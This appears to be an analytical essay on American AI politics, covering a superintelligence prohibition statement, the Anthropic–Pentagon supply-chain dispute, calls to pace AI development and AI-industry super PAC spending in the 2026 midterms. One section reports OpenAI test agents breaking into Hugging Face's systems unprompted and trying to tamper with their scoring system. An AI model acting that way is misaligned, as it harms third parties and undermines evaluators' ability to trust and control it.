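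The introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks", which a system could reach much sooner. Neither text explains who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how governments would enforce the prohibition. Expert estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, so the wait for consensus could be indefinite. Yet Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

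This vagueness helped the statement attract people who agreed on little else. The statement concerns an end rather than the technical means, which is part of what makes an issue easy in Carmines and Stimson's sense. Signatories on the right included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that companies wanted AI to "groom our kids" and serve advertisements, a grievance about business that someone could hold without believing that AI could cause extinction.

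Gizmodo also noted that the signatories included former members of Congress from both parties. The politicians the organisers named most prominently had left office too, so they did not have to face a primary or an angry president. Campaigners who wanted to show a wide coalition compiled the list. It shows that a prominent conservative could sign in 2025 without leaving the movement, but not how many conservatives agreed. Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation, reported the statement as ordinary news when it had about 29,000 signatures. By the following July the statement had 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

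In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people with no opinion.

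### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Eight days before the launch, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted by 404 Media. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

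Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that California's SB 53 exempted businesses with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold, so the law's heaviest duties fell on Anthropic and not on start-ups. Regulatory capture requires a rule that hurts a firm's rivals more than the firm itself, so this answers the charge as far as SB 53 is concerned.

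A better version of Sacks's argument is that, even without exemptions, a company that helps write early rules can turn its existing practices into the legal standard, so that compliance costs it little while competitors have to reorganise. Fear of catastrophe also helps to justify later, stricter rules that only rich companies can meet. This is possible, but the argument needs evidence that Anthropic's warnings changed with its commercial position, and Sacks's post offered only an accusation about motive.

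Democrats heard the same charge from people who had no connection with Trump. In November 2025 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, demanded that Congress make AI regulation an immediate priority after Anthropic reported an AI-assisted hacking campaign. LeCun, the Turing Award winner who considers the extinction risk negligible, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. So the charge is not a reliable sign of party loyalty.

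Amodei nevertheless responded as if party loyalty was at issue. He praised Vice-President JD Vance's remarks on AI, listed Anthropic's federal contracts, and pointed out that the company had hired Republicans. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its competitors. These points addressed the suspicion that the company and its software were aligned with the left, not whether SB 53 favours large companies. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, defended Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), but his support was unlikely to ease that suspicion.

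### The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic

Sacks objected that Anthropic wanted governments to restrict AI companies. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to the limits Anthropic wanted to place on the government's use of its models. The Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement in July 2025. By February 2026 it was insisting that its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

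In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic refused two uses of its models. One was mass surveillance of Americans, which he thought AI could make far more intrusive by assembling data that the government can already buy without a warrant. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" for defence one day, but considered current models too unreliable. Neither argument relies on a risk of human extinction, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could support Anthropic here. Someone who fears superintelligence could still prefer that elected officials decide how the military uses AI.

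Officials had a serious argument that Congress and the courts set limits on surveillance and weapons, and that a commander cannot plan an operation around software whose supplier may have decided in advance which lawful orders it will carry out. But their threats against Anthropic were hard to reconcile. They said they might label the company a security risk, and also that they might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling businesses to meet national needs, to make it remove its safeguards.

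In a post quoted by The Singju Post, Trump wrote that Anthropic's "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk. Fortune (2026) reported that when CBS asked Amodei what he would tell the president, he replied, "we are patriotic Americans", and said that the uses Anthropic had refused were contrary to American values. Both men appealed to patriotism, but Trump's post also called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which gave Republicans a partisan reason to distrust it.

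In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal district court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Main reason | Officials were punishing the company for public criticism | The company could limit what its models do for the military |
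| Effect | Designation blocked | Designation in force for defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". If her finding is right, the dispute was partly about status, because officials were punishing Anthropic for failing to defer to them.

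The Washington judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. They read the law as concerning "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The two rulings can therefore both stand.

The technical question in Washington was whether a supplier could interfere with a model the military was already using. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning would apply to almost any AI developer that attaches conditions to its product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, did not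 think the law covered a contractor that honestly and openly enforced its restrictions.

The judges did not simply follow party. Trump nominated both members of the majority, but another Republican, George H. W. Bush, nominated Henderson. Biden nominated Lin. The ruling keeps Anthropic out of defence work, including contractors' work for the department, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

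The disputes over regulation and military use overlapped in the arguments about the rehearing, where both sides found catastrophic risk useful in a case about contracts. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Sacks had treated such warnings as exaggerated for profit, but the think tank used them as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Catholic theologians and former security officials, including Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA under Obama, supported the company (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

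### Break-ins during testing, and calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents also tried to interfere with the system scoring them. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. That same month, Anthropic disclosed less serious break-ins by its own models.

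The public could judge the incidents much more easily than a compute threshold, but people could still disagree about what caused them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes the choice as between autonomous behaviour by an uncontrollable technology and ordinary negligence across the industry. Better security and penalties for careless companies might be enough if negligence was the cause, but if the models were the problem, more capable versions could be worse however careful the staff were.

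On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* reports that the number soon reached 1,273 and that the signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing development. This is a more limited request than a slowdown, since a government could fund the tools without using them.

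OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face attack and the use of AI to build its successors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly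 reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of its employees, checking its safety practices and reporting incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

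Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then heavily qualified his support, saying he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

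### A refusal, an accord and an investigation

Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" and warning that it would give China an advantage. His argument is strongest against an American slowdown that China does not join, because nobody has shown how to verify that a foreign government is not still training a model in secret. Amodei partly agrees. He does not want China to overtake the United States and its allies, and he proposes tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, denounced Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that a joint slowdown would be hard to negotiate.

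Although the administration favoured rapid AI development, it restricted the release of several frontier models during June and July, with few published rules. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Trump was evidently willing to delay a particular model on security grounds, but not to accept a general limit on the pace of development.

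On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company as a security risk.

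| Document | What it asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Governments, by means left open |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | The US government, with other countries |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower gains in capability, starting with outside evaluators | Companies first, then governments |
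| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits, no slowdown | The companies that signed |

Other Republicans continued to treat AI as dangerous. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A year earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. By presenting an investigation as holding a large company to account, Hawley can act on a dangerous incident without endorsing Amodei or openly opposing Trump.

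Only some Democrats adopted the fear that Trump had dismissed. Murphy and Blumenthal treated advanced AI as a grave danger. But Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats had opposed the state's 2024 bill partly because it focused on hypothetical disasters, and Democratic governors in California and New York later removed the power to stop a risky release. Lori Trahan's November plan for minimum federal standards covers oversight of developers, not the pace of research. Zaller's model would predict little partisan sorting over catastrophic risk from such mixed messages. It would predict more over a slowdown, because the president has spoken plainly about it.

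### Testing evidence against party cues

A shock that everyone can see should bring the parties closer together if evidence drives opinion, while Trump's refusal should push them apart if party cues drive it. The first prediction is uncertain, because people who start with different beliefs can learn the same thing and end up further apart.

Suppose one voter sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and another sees a 2% chance. Both think an incident like the July break-in is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each should multiply their odds by five:

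10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or about 36%.

2% is odds of 1 to 49, which become 5 to 49, or about 9%.

The gap between the parties grows from 8 points to about 26, although both have become more worried for the same reason. Only overwhelming evidence would nearly close it. If the incident were a thousand times as likely in the dangerous world, they would end at about 99% and 95%. The direction in which each party moves is therefore a better test than the size of the gap. Shared evidence should move both parties the same way, while a cue from Trump should make Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried.

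The available polls are weak evidence of a partisan cue. The share saying that AI was moving too fast was about 4 points higher among Democrats and 16 points lower among Republicans in AP-NORC's autumn poll than in YouGov's early-summer poll. The pollsters' different samples and wording could have lowered the Republican share. Fewer people in the later poll avoided choosing a speed, but that alone could not have lowered it.

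The break-in and Trump's refusal also both came between the two polls, so comparing the polls can show at most their combined effect. Evidence could have moved Republicans towards concern in August, and Trump could have moved them back in September. To separate these effects, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question in June, August and October. Annenberg's panel has the right design, but its published rounds ended in July. The ABC poll's question about extinction has no earlier results for comparison.

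Even a clear Republican shift after Trump spoke would not prove that voters had stopped believing in the danger, because people asked whether AI is moving too fast may be judging how the president has handled it. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his performance on AI, and a loyal Republican could answer "about right" to avoid siding with his critics. Asking whether AI could escape human control, without mentioning speed or government, would come closer to measuring belief in catastrophic risk.

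### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share sale before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Some readers took the essay as publicity for the sale, since a warning that a product is almost too powerful to control advertises its power. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose serious risks, so public warnings can also give them some legal protection.

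Rules on pacing could help the leading companies directly, because an agreement to limit progress would tend to keep them ahead. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which is probably why Amodei says that some coordination would need government support. In July he had denied wanting to ban open-weight models to protect AI companies from competition. Two of the alternatives he offered were tighter chip controls and a crackdown on training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. He defends both as security measures, and they may be, but they also suit Anthropic because, as Quartz (2026) describes them, they would mainly hinder its Chinese competitors.

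The employees' letter cannot show whether sincere fear or self-interest is the motive, because both lead to the same request. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented example, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B. Higher numbers are better.

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
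| A slows | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A gains by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A frightened company would therefore keep racing and ask the government to impose rules on every company. A market leader that wanted to stop others catching up would do the same.

Costly actions are more informative. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It later shelved a planned release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are hard to explain as publicity, since each delayed work the companies could have sold. Legal caution is a more plausible explanation, because both companies' models had just broken into other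 people's systems and another incident could have been very expensive.

Anthropic's loss of the Pentagon's business is also ambiguous evidence. The $200 million agreement was worth about $100 million a year, or 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2025. The ban on contractors' use of its products in defence work probably threatened much more revenue. But Anthropic's refusal concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is evidence that the company will lose money for its principles, not that it sincerely believes its predictions of catastrophe.

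The promise to admit outside evaluators is the hardest part of the essay to explain as self-interest. Evaluators with employee-like access could find embarrassing failures just before a share sale, and they would burden Anthropic before any competitor. A company that only wanted attention could have published the essay without the promise. How much the promise burdens Anthropic will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

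AI executives' positions on a slowdown only roughly match their companies' commercial rank. Meta was behind the leaders and had reason to reject a pause that would keep it there, as Zuckerberg did. Musk's company was also behind, but he endorsed Amodei's argument. He risked little by doing so because he doubted that research would slow.

Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it also opposes broad preemption of state laws. This position leaves Anthropic exposed to stricter rules in any state, whereas a company seeking only its own convenience would want a single federal standard. Zvi, who fears catastrophe more than Amodei does, argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate and that by racing towards superintelligence it induces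 others to race as well.

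## AI industry money in the 2026 elections

Wealthy people in the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, wanted stricter rules and opposed blocking state laws unless such rules were in place. As in the dispute over California's 2024 bill, people with money in companies that faced the same rules took opposite sides, so the contest is a good test of the interest account.

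### Two networks, each with an arm for each party

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes its mission of opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The group followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily on crypto-friendly candidates from both parties in 2024. Congress later passed a major law the industry wanted.

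The largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. They gave $25 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The money came from the Brockmans personally, though headlines often called it OpenAI's.

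Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First in November 2025. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition has limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the non-profit's public education work, the non-profit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. It does not name those other donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the non-profit passed nearly $10 million to Public First's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026.

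| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | A single national framework should override them | Congress should not freeze them without adequate federal safeguards |
| Main known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
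| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Non-profit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The two networks' policies were closer than their advertising suggested. Both accepted some rules for AI and wanted to protect children online. Carson told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026) that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said his group supported the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed. The networks mainly disagreed over how much protection Congress should provide before overriding state laws.

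In June 2026 two Democratic operatives started a third group, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors included current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Other companies spent separately. Meta's super PACs, for example, planned to spend $65 million on state-level candidates.

### New York's 12th district

The networks fought each other hardest in Manhattan, where the Democratic congressman Jerry Nadler was retiring from a safe seat. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary in October 2025. Micah Lasher, another assembly member in the race, had co-sponsored the same law, but Leading the Future did not target him.

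CNBC attributes the attack on Bores largely to his having pushed for a tougher version of the law than the one Hochul signed. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought the spending was also a signal to other politicians that they could expect the same treatment if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input. Deterrence would explain why the network spent so heavily against one House candidate, whose vote could hardly have changed federal law, while tolerating the law he had written.

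An early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. Others attacked him on subjects that already angered Democrats. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and one advertisement claimed that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed the network. According to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Bores replied that he had left the company over the ICE contract. NewsTimes (2026) described another advertisement that linked him to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. Public First's side presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him.

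Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Published totals for spending in his favour range from $13 million to $19 million, partly because they include different groups.

| Spending for Bores | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $13.0 million | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto investor Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
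| Guardrails Alliance | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $16.6 million | $18.6 million |

The higher total matches the "nearly $19 million" that Jenkins reports for all three groups, so the $15 million and $19 million figures are compatible. The lower figure for Public First is also supported by Sledge (2026), who found in federal records for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. The $2 million difference between the two Public First figures may be spending that those records do not attribute to the race. With either figure, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least two to one.

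Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher had been the favourite and had received $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor for whom he once worked. These advantages could explain his victory without any help from Leading the Future. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He then promised much the same AI policies as Bores, so voters had not chosen between regulation and no regulation.

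Leading the Future's attack may have helped its target, Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in this account, which leaves out the millions that Bores's own supporters spent promoting him. The attack could have both raised his profile and cost him votes, and the two effects can't be separated using one election result.

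### Win rates in safe seats

Both networks claimed success after the general election in November. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time. One of the two was the Mississippi Senate race, where its candidate, the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost, according to PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026). Leading the Future therefore won 41 or 42 of its 48 races (85% to 88%), compared with 59% for Public First.

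Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which can raise a network's win rate even if its money has no effect. If, hypothetically, candidates had a 97% chance of winning in safe seats and a 50% chance in close ones, and the networks' money had no effect, about 97% of the candidates they backed in safe seats would still win, compared with about half of those they backed in close seats.

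| | Safe seats | Close seats | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40 | 8 | 42.8 of 48 | 89% |
| Network B | 5 | 12 | 10.9 of 17 | 64% |

The two networks could therefore have finished with similar win records even if their spending had changed no results. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores alone. Primary victories are also poor evidence of influence, because the networks often backed sitting members of Congress, who usually win. Their spending often failed in less certain races. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries.

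Leading the Future's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by Leading the Future or Public First in the closest races lost. Democrats did well across the country that night, so these defeats don't show that voters were punishing candidates for AI money. Public First's Republicans also lost, although they favoured regulation.

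The spending totals also require caution. White's tracker attributes $37.3 million to Leading the Future, well below the $54 million figure. The tracker covers spending for or against particular federal candidates, while the larger figure probably includes state races and other campaigning. The smaller figure is consistent with two other estimates, $27.4 million for the primaries and about $10 million for the general election. Advertisements by the non-profits are harder to trace because, as NOTUS explains, a non-profit can praise or criticise a named candidate on AI without revealing its donors if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

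If the industry spent the money mainly to send legislators a signal, the effect would appear in legislatures rather than in election returns. Researchers would need to know whether legislators who had planned strong AI bills dropped or softened them after seeing what happened to Bores. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will instead now fear angry voters more than industry money.

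### Why both networks funded both parties

Leading the Future spent $29.1 million supporting federal candidates, 65% of it on Republicans and 35% on Democrats. It spent nothing against Republicans, though some of them had helped to defeat preemption in Congress. Almost all of its spending against Democrats targeted Bores, so its opposition spending is weak evidence of which party the donors considered the greater threat. In July, Public First announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. The Democrats it supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI laws and won a seat in the House.

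Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, explained the group's spending on both parties by saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Leading the Future wants Congress to override state laws, which requires a new statute and therefore Democratic votes. Public First needs Republican votes for the same reason. A group that wanted only to stop federal rules would need just 41 senators to block a bill.

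The networks spent mostly in primaries, to influence which Democrat or which Republican would hold a seat. This is better evidence about whether the parties have sorted on AI. If every Democrat in Congress supported strict regulation and every Republican opposed it, a donor who cared about AI would spend money in close general elections to help one party win a majority. Spending in primaries makes sense if politicians in the same party disagree about AI, or if the donors thought those politicians could still be persuaded. Primaries could also be better value for money, since there are fewer voters to reach and the winner of a safe seat may stay in Congress for decades.

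Researchers at the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 of the advertisements and found that most did not highlight AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". In Manhattan, the group's Democratic arm attacked Bores over ICE. The same donors were therefore appealing to Trump's supporters in Texas and his opponents in New York.

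Strategists had good reason to advertise on subjects other than AI. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other. Light regulation was also unpopular, whereas Public First could mention a safety law in a Democratic primary and expect voters to approve. Whatever the reason, Texans who saw the Gober advertisement learned that Gober supported Trump, but not which AI rules Republicans should want. Such advertising relies on existing party loyalties and does little to align voters' views on AI with their party.

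News of who had paid for the advertisements may have had more effect than the advertisements themselves. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats across the country campaigning against the industry and its donors. On election night Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own technology could cause human extinction. He had turned a claim about catastrophic risk into a complaint about the rich, which voters can judge without deciding whether the claim is true. If other Democrats adopt this language and Republicans defend the companies, the donors will have helped create the partisan divide their networks were trying to avoid.

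### Support without obedience

Candidates have no enforceable obligation to the super PACs that support them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First had also run advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Both networks may have been trying to gain the goodwill of a candidate who was likely to win anyway.

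Other cases look less like defiance, because the candidates' support for regulation is consistent with the network's official position in favour of a national framework. The network spent $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". In May it endorsed three more Democrats, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation, Axios reported. The conflict will come when Congress decides how strict the framework should be and whether states may go further. A donor may still gain a great deal from candidates who accept regulation in general if those candidates settle for weak rules.

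Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million in 2026, but backed out after OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against Bores. Many of those employees own shares in the company, so if financial interest determined their positions, they should have welcomed a campaign for lighter rules. Some gave money to Guardrails Alliance instead. Their views on AI or on the use of money in politics evidently mattered more to them than a possible gain in share value, unless they thought the campaign was damaging OpenAI's reputation. Brockman's decision is easier to explain by financial interest, because an AI company depends on researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire.

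Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. He may have disliked the campaign against Bores. A Democratic victory was also likely by then, and an investor would want a working relationship with the new majority.

### Regulation, taxes and lost esteem

Some of the networks' donors had moved towards the Republicans, though the networks' bipartisan spending can obscure this. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions in this election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, both mostly to the Republican side. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, gave $360,000 to Biden and Harris's fundraising committee in 2023 and $1 million to a pro-Trump super PAC a year later. Commentators call such donors the "tech right" but disagree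 about why they shifted.

The simplest explanation for the switch is policy. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) attributes it to Trump's promise to leave the industry alone. In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz gave similar reasons for supporting Trump, citing the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI and its proposal to tax gains on unsold assets. Such a tax would have been costly for venture capitalists, whose wealth is mostly in shares of private companies.

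Older evidence suggests that regulation mattered more than taxes to technology entrepreneurs. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed them for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). The entrepreneurs supported redistribution, liberal social policies and openness to the rest of the world but were conservative about regulation, an unusual combination among wealthy Americans. Self-interest doesn't easily explain their support for redistribution, since they would help pay for it, and the researchers attributed the pattern partly to values common in the industry. Their opposition to regulation fit both their values and their interests, so either could explain it.

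The survey predates the move to the right, so it cannot directly explain that shift, but it shows that entrepreneurs already disliked regulation when most of them still favoured Democrats. Something else must have changed by 2024. Democrats had become more willing to regulate technology, which fits the interest account, but also more openly critical of the people who ran technology companies.

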